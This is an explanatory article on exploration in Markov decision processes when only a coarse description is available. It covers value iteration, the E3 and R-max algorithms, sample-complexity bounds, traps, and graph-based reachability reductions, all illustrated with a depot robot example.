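# Avoiding or limiting exploration in Markov decision processes when only a coarse description is available

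## Markov decision processes and coarse descriptions of them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step while chance decides part of what happens. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and health researchers now use it too. It is also the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour from rewards. Someone who knows all the probabilities in an MDP can calculate the best behaviour without trying anything in the real system. In practice the probabilities are often missing, and the usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent tries actions in the real system and observes what follows. Exploration takes time and money, and some actions destroy the machine that performs them. Much research therefore looks at how to explore little or not at all with less than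 the full model, such as a list of what can happen or a rough simulator.

### States, actions, policies and value

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for the starting state. The transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s,a), usually between 0 and 1, is what the agent receives for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier history also matters, such as how worn a robot's wheels are, the modeller must include it in the state.

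Langford's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. This suits problems in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a particular state. The difference doesn't affect the calculation of values, because averaging such a reward over the possible next states gives one that depends only on the current state and action.

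The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value. Discounting gives the agent a reason to be quick and keeps the sum of rewards finite even if the process never ends. It also acts as a soft horizon. With γ = 0.95, all rewards after about 152 steps add up to less than 0.01, by a formula that Langford gives.

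A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may choose randomly or use the agent's whole history, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The best achievable value is V\*(s). A policy is near-optimal if its value falls short of V\*(s) by no more than a stated margin ε.

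Whether ε is large or small depends on the scale of the values. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95. Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) multiplies all values by 1−γ to keep them between 0 and 1. For the same γ, a margin of 0.01 on his scale is 0.2 on the scale of Agarwal and colleagues, so anyone comparing guarantees from different papers has to convert them to the same scale.

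The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V\*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state under the best behaviour is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states to which that action may lead. The quantity in brackets is the action value, or Q-value, of a in s. An agent that always picks the action with the largest bracket behaves optimally.

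V\* appears on both sides of the equation, so it cannot be read off directly. Value iteration starts with the guess that every state has value zero, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that implies 226 sweeps are enough for a policy within 0.01 of the optimum when γ = 0.95.

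According to the same chapter, if estimated action values are wrong by at most e, a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2e/(1−γ) in value, or 40e when γ = 0.95. This is the worst case, in which small mistakes accumulate over many steps, and the loss is smaller in many problems.

### Planning, learning and exploration

Planning means computing a policy from a model one already has. Two planning methods are value iteration and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Neither requires acting in the real system. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the search for an optimal policy in a known model as a purely computational problem, with no statistical part. The computation can still be enormous. Kakade's examples of fully known environments include chess, Go and backgammon, which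 have short rules but far too many states to list.

An agent has to learn when the transition probabilities or the rewards are unknown. Langford describes exploration as choosing actions that may be worse than the best available ones but that yield information for later decisions. A trial is one execution, in the real system, of an action whose effect the agent does not yet know well enough. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of trials it needs to reach a stated accuracy and confidence. Trials differ from the examples in an ordinary training set because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets, and because any rewards it loses are real losses. Kakade writes that an agent that learns on the job must cope with its "youthful mistakes".

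A system can learn without exploring for itself. Kakade cites a 2001 helicopter project by Bagnell and Schneider, in which a pilot flew the helicopter by remote control. The researchers built a model of its dynamics from the flight data, then applied a planning method to the model. The pilot had the skill to fly into and out of flight conditions that the project could not otherwise have sampled.

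### Three kinds of access

How much trouble exploration causes depends on how the agent can reach the states it wants to know about.

In the most restrictive case, the agent learns from one continuous live run, which Kakade calls "one unbroken chain of experience". It can return to an earlier state only if its own actions take it there. If an action leads to a trap, a state from which the agent can never obtain good reward, its learning also ends.

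The problem is easier when runs can be restarted. In what Agarwal and colleagues call the episodic setting, the agent acts for a number of steps, then the system returns to a starting state and a new run begins. There are also stronger versions. In one, called a local simulator, the agent may restart from any state it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out that this is easy to arrange in most simulators by saving their state. Kakade also considers restarts from a fixed distribution over states. A designer who knows roughly which states a good policy visits can choose that distribution to match.

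The most informative of the three is a simulator that can be queried at any state, usually called a "generative model". Given a state and an action, it returns the reward and a next state drawn with the right probability. The agent can therefore learn about a state without first having to reach it. A generative model still provides less than full knowledge, since the user must estimate the probabilities from samples. The user can imitate an ordinary run by using each returned state in the next query, but an agent confined to ordinary runs cannot imitate a generative model, because it cannot jump to a state of its choice.

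The terms "online" and "sample" are not used consistently. Kakade's "online" setting has no restarts, whereas in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) each online episode starts afresh. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a "sample" from a generative model is a single transition, but a "sample" from online learning is an entire run of H steps, so one online sample corresponds to H generative-model samples.

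Whether a query counts as exploration depends on what is being queried, not on the name or the unit. A query to software takes computing time and endangers nothing, but its answers are only as good as the software. A query to a test rig that an engineer can set to any position is a trial in the real system, which may be expensive or dangerous.

Even with better access, a learner still needs to know something about the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study very large state spaces in which the learner has only a set of candidate policies and must find the best one. They prove that no method can do this in general with a reasonable number of samples, even if it can restart from any state already visited and the set contains an optimal policy. When there are few states, an agent with a generative model can avoid this difficulty by sampling every action in every state.

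### The depot example

A small problem lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A robot at a depot D has to reach a goal G by one of two routes.

- The action "short" leads to G with probability 1−x. With probability x the robot ends up wrecked, in state X, and stays there for good.
- The action "long" leads safely to a corridor C. There the robot pushes against a heavy door. Each push takes it to G with probability y, and otherwise it remains in C and can push again.

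Entering G gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. G leads to a fifth state, the end of the job, in which nothing more happens. The discount factor is 0.95. The reward for entering G counts as part of the step that leads there, so a successful short trip is worth 1, not 0.95.

The value of "short" follows at once. The robot receives 1 with probability 1−x and nothing otherwise:

value(short) = 1−x

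For "long", take the corridor first and write V(C) for its value. A push pays 1 with probability y. With probability 1−y the robot is back where it was, one step later, so the Bellman equation reads

V(C) = y + 0.95·(1−y)·V(C)

Solving for V(C) gives y/(1−0.95(1−y)). The step from D to C takes time and pays nothing, which costs one more factor of 0.95:

value(long) = 0.95·y/(1−0.95(1−y))

With y = 0.5, the corridor is worth 0.952 and the long route 0.905, so "short" is better only if x is below 0.095. The true x is 0.12, which makes "short" worth 0.88, so the robot should take the long route.

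Value iteration eventually reaches the same answer. After the first sweep, the estimate for "short" is already 0.88, while the estimate for "long" is 0 because the reward at G has not yet propagated back through the corridor. Over the next four sweeps, the estimate for "long" rises to 0.475, 0.701, 0.808 and 0.859, and it overtakes "short" on the sixth.

The break-even point moves with y. A stiffer door makes the long route slower, and the robot should then accept a greater risk of a wreck:

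| y | value(long) | "short" is better if x is below | Better route at x = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.208 | short |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.095 | long |
| 0.8 | 0.938 | 0.062 | long |
| 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.050 | long |

The right choice also depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.95, with y = 0.5, the long route would be worth only 0.818, and "short" would be the right choice even at x = 0.12. The discount factor expresses how impatient the robot's owner ought to be, which data about the door or the wrecks can't determine.

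In the example, the wrong choice loses only about 0.025 on average (0.905 − 0.88), so either route is acceptable to someone who only needs a policy within 0.05 of the best. A wreck is also no worse in this model than a delivery that never arrives. If the robot is expensive, the designer has to reflect that in the rewards. With a penalty of 1 for entering X, "short" would be worth 1−2x, and the break-even point would fall from 0.095 to 0.048.

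### Coarse descriptions

The depot example shows why a full model is often unnecessary. When y = 0.5, choosing a route requires knowing only whether x is above or below 0.095. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a generative model, one can find a near-optimal policy from fewer sampled transitions than the transition table has entries, which is too few to learn the whole table accurately.

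A coarse description is any knowledge of the problem that falls short of the full MDP. It may take the following forms, here with what each could amount to at the depot:

- the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities: "short" can end in G or in X, and nobody knows how often
- ranges of probabilities, for instance an upper and a lower limit on x
- records of earlier journeys, which may cover one route well and the other hardly at all
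- structure, such as the fact that every push at the door has the same chance of success, so that a single number describes them all
- an optimistic rough model, in which no route looks worse than it really is, or a list of candidate models that contains the true one
- a simulator that gets some of the physics wrong and so has the wrong x or y
- demonstrations by a person who can do the task, or a helper who can advise the robot or take over from it

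Engineers on real projects usually know some parts of the problem in detail and others only coarsely. For example, an engineer may know the door well from long use, but know only that a robot once failed to come back from the short route.

With such knowledge, one can aim either to find a good policy without any trials or to bound the number of trials in advance. In the second case, the guarantee is typically that after at most N trials, the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ.

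The description and ε together determine which aim is realistic. Suppose that y = 0.5 and that x is either 0.05 or 0.15. Then "short" is worth 0.95 or 0.85 respectively, and "long" is worth 0.905 in both cases. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.05 needs no trials, because "long" is never more than 0.045 below the best. No policy chosen in advance can guarantee a loss of at most 0.02. "Long" loses too much if x is 0.05, "short" loses too much if x is 0.15, and the best random mixture can still lose about 0.025. A designer who insists on 0.02 therefore needs either more knowledge or some trials of the short route.

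## Estimating what exploration would cost

Before learning by trial in a real system, one can estimate how many trials it will take and often how many accidents it will cause. The estimate requires a list of the unknown probabilities, the accuracy needed and a rough idea of how often a trial goes wrong.

### One unknown probability

Suppose that the depot's owner understands the door well (y = 0.5) but does not know x, the chance that "short" wrecks the robot. The owner could send robots by the short route n times and take the fraction of wrecks as an estimate of x. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by more than t:

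P(error greater than t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, this comes to ln(40)/0.005, or 738 trials. Since the true x is 0.12, about 89 of those trials end in a wreck.

The number of trials needed depends far more on accuracy than on confidence. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increases it from 738 to 1,060. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it from 738 to 18,445, and those trials would cause about 2,200 wrecks.

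Hoeffding's bound holds for every possible x, so it gives more trials than necessary when the bad outcome is rare. Knowing even a loose upper limit on a probability can therefore prevent many wrecks. If the owner already knew that x was at most 0.15, the usual normal approximation would give about 196 trials and 24 wrecks.

The owner can also calculate the most the trials could gain. If "short" never failed, it would be worth 1 per job, compared with 0.905 for "long", a gain of 0.095. An owner with 200 jobs left could therefore gain at most 19 deliveries by learning x, and would run out of jobs before the 738th trial.

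With several unknown numbers, the simplest approach is to divide δ equally among them. To estimate both x and y within 0.05, the owner needs 877 observations of each. Additional unknowns require relatively few extra observations of each, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. For 20 unknown probabilities, the owner needs 1,337 observations of each.

Some unknowns need less accuracy than others, however. An error of 0.05 in x changes the value of "short" by 0.05, but the same error in y, near y = 0.5, changes the value of "long" by only about 0.01. Even an error of 0.19 in y keeps the value of "long" within 0.05 of the truth, and 61 pushes at the door, none of which endangers a robot, are enough to estimate y that accurately.

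### Why random trying fails

At the depot, the robot can try "short" whenever it is at D. In larger problems, an agent may have to make many correct choices before it reaches the part of the system it needs to learn about.

The combination lock, a standard example, has 20 positions with two actions at each. One action moves the agent to the next position and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent receives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row.

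Let E(k) be the average number of steps that an agent choosing at random needs for k correct choices in a row. It must first make k−1 correct choices and then take one more step. Half the time this step succeeds, and half the time the agent has to start again:

E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + ½·E(k)

This simplifies to E(k) = 2·E(k−1) + 2. Starting from E(0) = 0, the next averages are 2, 6 and 14, and the general formula is 2^(k+1) − 2. For 20 positions the average is 2,097,150 steps. Each further position roughly doubles the average, so a lock with 30 positions takes about 2.1 billion steps.

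An agent that remembers what each action did can open the same lock in at most 230 steps if it knows that each action always has the same effect. It tries each of the 40 combinations of position and action at most once. After an error, it walks back through the positions it has already solved to the nearest untried action, which adds at most 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 steps in total. The saving comes entirely from planning a route to untried actions rather than reaching them by chance.

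### E3 and R-max

When outcomes are random, one try of each action is not enough, and the agent needs a rule for when it has seen enough. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, provided such a rule in an algorithm named E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". It divides the states into known and unknown ones and works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action that it has tried least often there and records the result.
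2. Once it has tried every action in a state m times, the state becomes known.
3. On arriving in a known state, the agent builds a model of the known states alone. Every transition out of them leads to one extra state, which pays nothing and has no exit.
4. The agent makes two plans in this model. One earns as much reward as possible. The other has the greatest chance of reaching the extra state within T steps, which in the real system means reaching an unknown state.
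5. If the first plan is good enough, the agent stops and returns it. Otherwise it follows the second plan for up to T steps and continues learning.

The proof works because at least one of the two plans must be useful. Suppose the best policy in the real system earns at least α more over T steps than any policy in the known part. The difference must come from runs that leave the known part. If G is the most any run can earn, that policy's chance of leaving must be at least α/G. The agent can therefore either earn nearly the best possible reward or reach an unknown state with a reasonable probability. It can't keep reaching unknown states forever, because each visit brings that state closer to being known.

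In the version of E3 that does not know the optimal value in advance, the agent explores whenever its chance of reaching an unknown state is high enough. As Kearns and Singh note, it then visits every state it can reach in reasonable time before it uses what it has learned. This is a poor strategy if some of those visits incur large penalties. Kearns and Singh also contrast E3 with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a single exploratory action. E3 instead follows a plan of many steps towards an unknown state, as the combination lock requires.

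Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with one. Their algorithm keeps a record for each pair of state and action. Until the agent has tried a pair often enough, it assumes that the pair leads to a fictitious state that gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, for ever. The agent follows the best policy under this model. Either that policy leads to an unknown pair, which the agent then learns about, or it is already close to the best. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies and plans again.

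This principle is known as optimism under uncertainty. At the depot, a discounted version of R-max with Rmax = 1 values an untried "short" at 20 and a well-understood "long" at 0.905, so it keeps sending robots by the short route until the pair counts as known. With a threshold of 738 trials, it wrecks about 89 robots before it stops choosing "short". Specifying that a job can yield a reward only once doesn't help much, because the optimistic value of "short" is then 1, which is still above 0.905. More specific prior knowledge can lower this optimistic value further.

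Both algorithms have polynomial bounds, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/ε. In the combination lock, by contrast, choosing actions at random takes exponentially many steps. Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. The bound for E3 contains the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the bound by at least 32.

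R-max treats a state-action pair as known after a fixed number of trials, which in all but extreme cases is about (4NT·Rmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states and T is roughly the time the best policy takes to approach its long-run average reward. With five states, T = 100, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 40,000³, or 64 trillion trials of each pair. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that their own bounds are "far too large" to show practical relevance, though they expect much better performance on natural problems. The bounds prove that efficient exploration is possible in principle, but they can't be used to estimate how many trials a particular problem will need.

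### The least that any algorithm needs

A lower bound is more informative for budgeting, because it applies to every algorithm that offers the same guarantee. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved one with an explicit constant. They consider runs of H steps that can restart, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The transition probabilities may differ from one step of the run to the next, so the agent has to learn about the same state separately for each step. For any algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ in every such problem, there is a problem in which it needs, on average, at least

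(1/3456) · H³SA/ε² · ln(1/δ)

runs. The result requires ε to be at most H/24 and δ at most 1/16, along with a technical condition on the number of states that the cases below satisfy. All of them use two actions and δ = 0.05:

| States | Steps per run | ε | Runs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 0.12 | 3,700 |
| 18 | 100 | 1 | 31,200 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.5 | 124,800 |
| 66 | 100 | 1 | 114,400 |

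Total reward can't exceed H, so ε is 1 per cent of the maximum in every row except the third. If ε stays at a fixed percentage of the maximum, the number of runs grows in proportion to H. Each run is also longer, so the total number of steps grows with H². The second row requires about 3.1 million steps.

The hard problems in the proof resemble a search for one slightly biased coin. The agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, then walks down a branching tree and takes a final action. This action leads to a good or bad state with equal probability, except that one combination of moment, branch and action makes the good state slightly more likely. The agent has to find that combination, and the number of possible combinations grows with H, S and A. Telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one also takes many tosses. The constant would be very different in a problem where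 one action is plainly better than the rest, so the bound limits what can be guaranteed in general but does not predict how much exploration a particular machine would need.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that an optimistic algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² runs, apart from logarithmic factors. The two results depend on S, A, H and ε in the same way. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only after a very large number of runs. UCBVI, for example, first needed on the order of S³AH³ runs, which is about 12 billion in the second row's problem. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement.

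They also point out that no algorithm can improve on this order even with a generative model, which can sample any state on request. So in the worst case, most of the samples are needed to tell similar probabilities apart, not to reach the right state. Structural knowledge can help more than a generative model. If the probabilities stay the same throughout a run, the lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues loses one factor of H, which is 100 in the second row.

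For discounted problems the corresponding rate is SA/((1−γ)³ε²). Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved a lower bound of this order for agents learning from a live run. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that with a generative model it suffices to draw the same number of samples for every pair, estimate the probabilities from them and plan as if the estimates were correct. Their theorem has explicit constants. For the depot's five states and two actions, with γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it gives a sample size of about 350 billion.

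The gap between 350 billion and 738 has several causes. The theorem's constant is large because a proof that covers every case rarely gives a tight bound. The theorem also allows values as high as 20, but no value at the depot exceeds 1. Mainly, though, the theorem assumes that every transition probability is unknown, while the depot's owner knows all of them except x. A budget should therefore start from the few numbers that are unknown, and the general formulas apply only when nobody can say which numbers those are.

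### Traps and the ergodicity assumption

None of these bounds limits the harm done by a single trial. A robot that keeps taking the short route has only an 8 per cent chance of surviving 20 trips, so unless someone replaces it after a wreck, it never gets near 738 trials.

Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, though the exact condition varies. Zurek and Chen call an MDP "communicating" if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Such an MDP has a finite diameter, which is the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a stronger condition, in which every state remains reachable from every other whatever fixed policy the agent follows. The depot meets neither condition, because no action leads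 out of X.

Without the assumption, the guarantees remain true but mean much less. In the discounted case, Kearns and Singh guarantee that E3 will stop in some state with a policy that is near-optimal *from that state*. They chose this wording because, under discounting, an agent can never make up for rewards it lost early on. If the robot tries "short" and ends up wrecked in X, every policy has value 0 from there, so the robot's policy is optimal and the guarantee holds.

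The usual count of mistakes has the same flaw. It includes only the steps at which the agent does worse than the best it could do from its current state. A wrecked robot has no better option, so it makes no further mistakes, and an algorithm that wrecks its robot on the first trip can score very well.

Average reward over an unlimited time doesn't solve the problem either. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its average reward from the worst starting state. In a problem with a trap that gives no reward, this value is 0 for every policy, so any behaviour meets the standard. They defend the definition with a case where one action in the first state is right and the others lead somewhere bad. A learner with no prior knowledge can't tell which is right without trying the others. They accept that their results are mainly of interest where every state remains reachable.

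Their defence is sound for an agent that knows nothing, but few engineers are in that position. An engineer who knows only the possible outcomes of each action can check whether any of them is irreversible. If one is, an exploration guarantee is useful only if someone can restart the system after a failure, and each restart then counts towards the budget. The alternatives are to confine trials to states from which the agent can return, as Moldovan and Abbeel's safe exploration algorithm does, or to get the missing knowledge in some other way.

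### Costs in real systems

Converting the number of runs into time or patients often shows whether exploration is feasible. If one run takes ten minutes on a machine that runs continuously, the 31,200 runs in the table take about seven months. In medicine, each run is a patient. The table's first row could describe a treatment with 12 decisions, for which a general guarantee would require at least 3,700 patients. Many of them would receive treatment chosen partly to gain information. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) makes the same objection to methods judged by their average performance over time, because a clinical trial cannot keep giving people a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

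Trials can be scarce in industrial-scale control, as they are in nuclear fusion research. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications in Nuclear Fusion*, Mehta (2023) worked on tokamaks, machines that hold extremely hot plasma in a magnetic field. Testing one action in one state can take many hours of computer simulation or costly time on the machine. Mehta ran experiments at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility, and during 2022 his group had to fit some of them into other researchers' sessions. Under such conditions, even the depot's 738 trials would be hard to obtain.

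The machine is also at risk. In March 2023, the DIII-D vessel was breached during one of the experiments, and the facility then changed its operating limits to prevent a repeat. Mehta mentions the breach in his acknowledgements but doesn't give a cause, so it is not evidence against any particular learning algorithm. But the breach shows why operators would not let an optimistic algorithm try every action in every state.

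## Deciding from the possible outcomes alone

The answers to some questions about an MDP depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are. Someone who can list the possible outcomes of every action can compute these answers without any trials. The list forms a graph, with arrows from each state to its actions and from each action to the states it may lead to. Such a model, which records only whether each probability is zero or positive, is sometimes called a numberless MDP.

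### What the graph settles

The table sorts some questions about the depot by the knowledge needed to answer them. It assumes that x and y are positive and that the list of outcomes is correct.

| Question | What one needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot reach G at all? | the graph | yes, by either route |
| Can it reach G with probability 1? | the graph | yes, by the long route |
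| Can it rule out a wreck? | the graph | yes, by the long route |
| How likely is "short" to succeed? | x | 1−x |
| How many pushes does the door take on average? | y | 1/y |
| Which route has the higher discounted value? | x, y and γ | it varies |

Reaching a goal with probability 1 is called almost-sure reachability. The word "almost" allows for runs that never reach the goal but together have probability 0. The robot could in principle fail at every push, but the chance of n failures in a row is (1−y)^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, for any y above zero. However, almost-sure reachability sets no deadline. If y = 0.01, the door has a 37 per cent chance of still being shut after 100 pushes.

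Linear temporal logic is a formal language for more complicated goals, such as "keep returning to the depot and never enter the yard". Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, for every such goal, the graph alone determines the states from which an agent can achieve it with probability 1. Fast graph algorithms can find these states.

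### Finding a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1

The following algorithm finds such a policy if one exists:

1. Treat the goal as the end of the run and ignore whatever comes after it.
2. Search backwards from the goal to find every state that has no path to it.
3. Remove every action that may lead to one of those states, however small the chance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining actions until nothing changes.
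5. In each state that still has a path to the goal, choose an action that may lead one step closer to it.

In the depot example, the wreck, X, is the only state with no path to G in the first round, so the algorithm removes "short", which may lead there. In the second round, D still has a path to G through the corridor C, and X is still the only state without one, so the algorithm stops. The resulting policy takes the long route and pushes until the door opens. The algorithm doesn't use the values of x and y, so it would remove "short" even if it wrecked only one robot in a million, and would keep "long" even if the door opened only once in a thousand pushes.

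Larger problems can need several rounds. Suppose D had another action, leading to a side yard whose only exit was the short route. In the first round, the yard still has a path to G. Once the algorithm removes the short route, the yard has no path to G, so in the next round it removes the action that leads into the yard.

Let n be the number of remaining states and p the smallest nonzero transition probability. From any remaining state, the policy has a chance of at least p^(n−1) of reaching the goal within n−1 steps. If it fails, the agent is still in a remaining state and can try again, so the chance of failing k times in a row is at most (1−p^(n−1))^k, which goes to 0 as k grows. The policy therefore reaches the goal with probability 1 for any p above zero, although p affects how long this takes. Any policy that uses a removed action has some chance of ending up in a state from which reaching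 the goal is no longer certain.

### End components

An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which an agent using only those actions can travel from any state to any other and never leaves the set. At the depot, X forms an end component by itself, but C does not, because a push may lead to G. If the robot also had an action "back" from C to D, D and C would form an end component with the actions "long" and "back".

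All states in an end component have the same best chance of reaching the goal, because the agent can first travel to whichever state has the best exit. One can therefore merge them into a single state, and the probabilities of the actions inside it don't affect this chance. Suppose "long" sometimes leaves the robot at D because its wheels slip. The slip rate affects the journey time but not the chance of eventual arrival, so an owner who cares only about arrival doesn't need to estimate it.

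End components also interfere with computation. One version of value iteration keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's chance of reaching the goal, and improves both until they meet. Palasamudram and colleagues give an example with two states that lead only to each other. Their bounds start at 0 and 1 and never change, because each state's bounds depend on the other's. The starting state's true value is 0.5, but its bounds get stuck at 0.5 and 1. Merging the two states solves the problem, because the merged state has no exit and the algorithm can set its value to 0.

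### The never-worse relation

When no policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the agent has to compare risks, but the graph can still rule out some actions. In a more dangerous depot, each push opens the door with probability y, wrecks the robot with probability z and otherwise leaves it in C. The long route succeeds with probability y/(y+z). Another action, "yard", takes the robot across a yard, after which it is either in C or wrecked.

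"Yard" can't be better than "long", because at best it brings the robot to C, and "long" always does that. So the owner can delete "yard" without knowing how dangerous it is. "Short" has to stay, because its chance of success, 1−x, may be higher or lower than y/(y+z).

Le Roux and Pérez (2018), in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general relation. Let μ be any assignment of probabilities that makes exactly the listed outcomes possible. Let Val^μ(v) be the best chance of reaching the goal from v, where v is either a state or an action in a state. A set W is never worse than v if

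for every μ, some w in W has Val^μ(v) ≤ Val^μ(w).

Different members of W may be at least as good as v for different μ. An action can therefore be superfluous even if no single alternative is at least as good for every μ, as long as at least one is for each μ.

Le Roux and Pérez prove that two simplifications preserve the best chance of reaching the goal. The first merges states that are never worse than each other, such as all the states of an end component. The second then deletes any action if the other actions in the same state are never worse than it.

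The order of merging states and deleting actions matters. In the original depot with the extra action "back", going back is never worse than pushing, because the robot can always return to C and push later. An owner who deleted "push" for that reason would leave the robot with only the short route. If the owner first merges D and C, "long" and "back" become loops from the merged state to itself and drop out, and "push" remains.

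The proof also shows that when the relation does not hold, some probabilities make v almost certain to reach the goal while every member of W is almost certain to fail. At the dangerous depot, x = 0.01, y = 0.001 and z = 0.1 give "short" a 99 per cent chance of success and "long" a 1 per cent chance. With x = 0.99, y = 0.1 and z = 0.001, the two chances swap. So a list of outcomes can prove that deleting an action does not lower the chance of success, but when it cannot prove this, it cannot prove that the chance falls by at most 0.05 either. A guarantee of that kind requires at least ranges for the probabilities.

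### Computing the relation

Deciding whether W is never worse than v is coNP-complete. This means a "no" answer always has a proof that a computer can check quickly, but no algorithm can decide every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

To prove a "no" answer, one divides the graph into layers. The top layer contains a path from v to the goal, and all of W lies in lower layers. No state has an action in a higher layer than its own, and every action that may lead to a higher layer may also lead to a lower one. One can then choose probabilities that make the downward outcomes far more likely than the upward ones, so an agent starting in W almost never reaches the goal.

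Le Roux and Pérez show that the problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into a question about the never-worse relation. The known problem asks whether a directed graph contains two paths that share no points, one between each of two given pairs of points. In the translated version, every state has only one action, so the difficulty comes from the possible outcomes, not the number of choices.

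In practice, one can use an approximation that runs in polynomial time. It starts with relations that are easy to establish, such as those within end components, and derives more of them with rules such as these:

- If every path from v to the goal passes through states to which W is never worse, then W is never worse than v.
- If the agent can get from v, with probability 1, either to the goal or to some state that is never worse than w, then v is never worse than w.

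The algorithm applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Instead of checking every possible set W, it can check only sets of actions available in the same state. At the dangerous depot, the rule about paths justifies deleting "yard", since every path from there to G passes through C. The approximation may miss some safe deletions, but every deletion it makes is justified.

Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2023), in *Graph-Based Reductions for Parametric and Weighted MDPs*, corrected small errors in the earlier rules and strengthened them, so their version is the better one to implement. They also extended the relation to final outcomes of different worth, such as a delivery, a safe return with the parcel and a wreck, and proved that it then depends only on how the outcomes rank. A designer who can rank the outcomes, but can't say how much worse a wreck is than a failed delivery, can therefore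 still delete actions. The exact values matter only for choosing between the remaining actions.

Sometimes the designer also knows that certain probabilities are linked, for instance that two doors are equally likely to open. More relations may then hold, but deciding exactly which ones do is at least as hard as it is without the links. Ignoring the links is safe, because any relation that holds for all probabilities also holds for linked ones.

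### How many probabilities need no learning

The never-worse relation can shorten exploration when some actions remain undecided. Bharadwaj, Le Roux and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction Techniques for Model Checking and Learning in MDPs*, tested an early version of the method on a simulated robot in a grid. The robot had to reach a target cell without entering any forbidden cell. Each move took it to the intended cell with a probability between 0.75 and 0.80, and otherwise to a cell next to that one. The learner knew the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, and used a variant of R-max to find a policy within 0.01 of the best with 95 per cent confidence. In one 10×10 grid, the results were:

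| | No reduction | Older reductions | New reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs to learn | 400 | 102 | 8 |
| Runs | 1,133,243 | 948,882 | 83,564 |
| Steps | 11,683,438 | 7,848,560 | 734,465 |

The older reductions merge end components and the states whose best chance of success is 0 or 1. The new reductions cut the number of steps by 94 per cent. The older ones cut it by 33 per cent, according to the paper's figures. The paper's text gives 67 per cent, but that is the share of steps that remained.

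This grid was also unusually favourable. In larger grids with randomly placed obstacles, the new reductions left roughly a third of the pairs on average (166 of 564, 288 of 900 and 570 of 1,600). Even in the favourable grid, the 83,564 runs still needed would take about 19 months if each took ten minutes on a real machine, compared with more than 21 years without any reduction.

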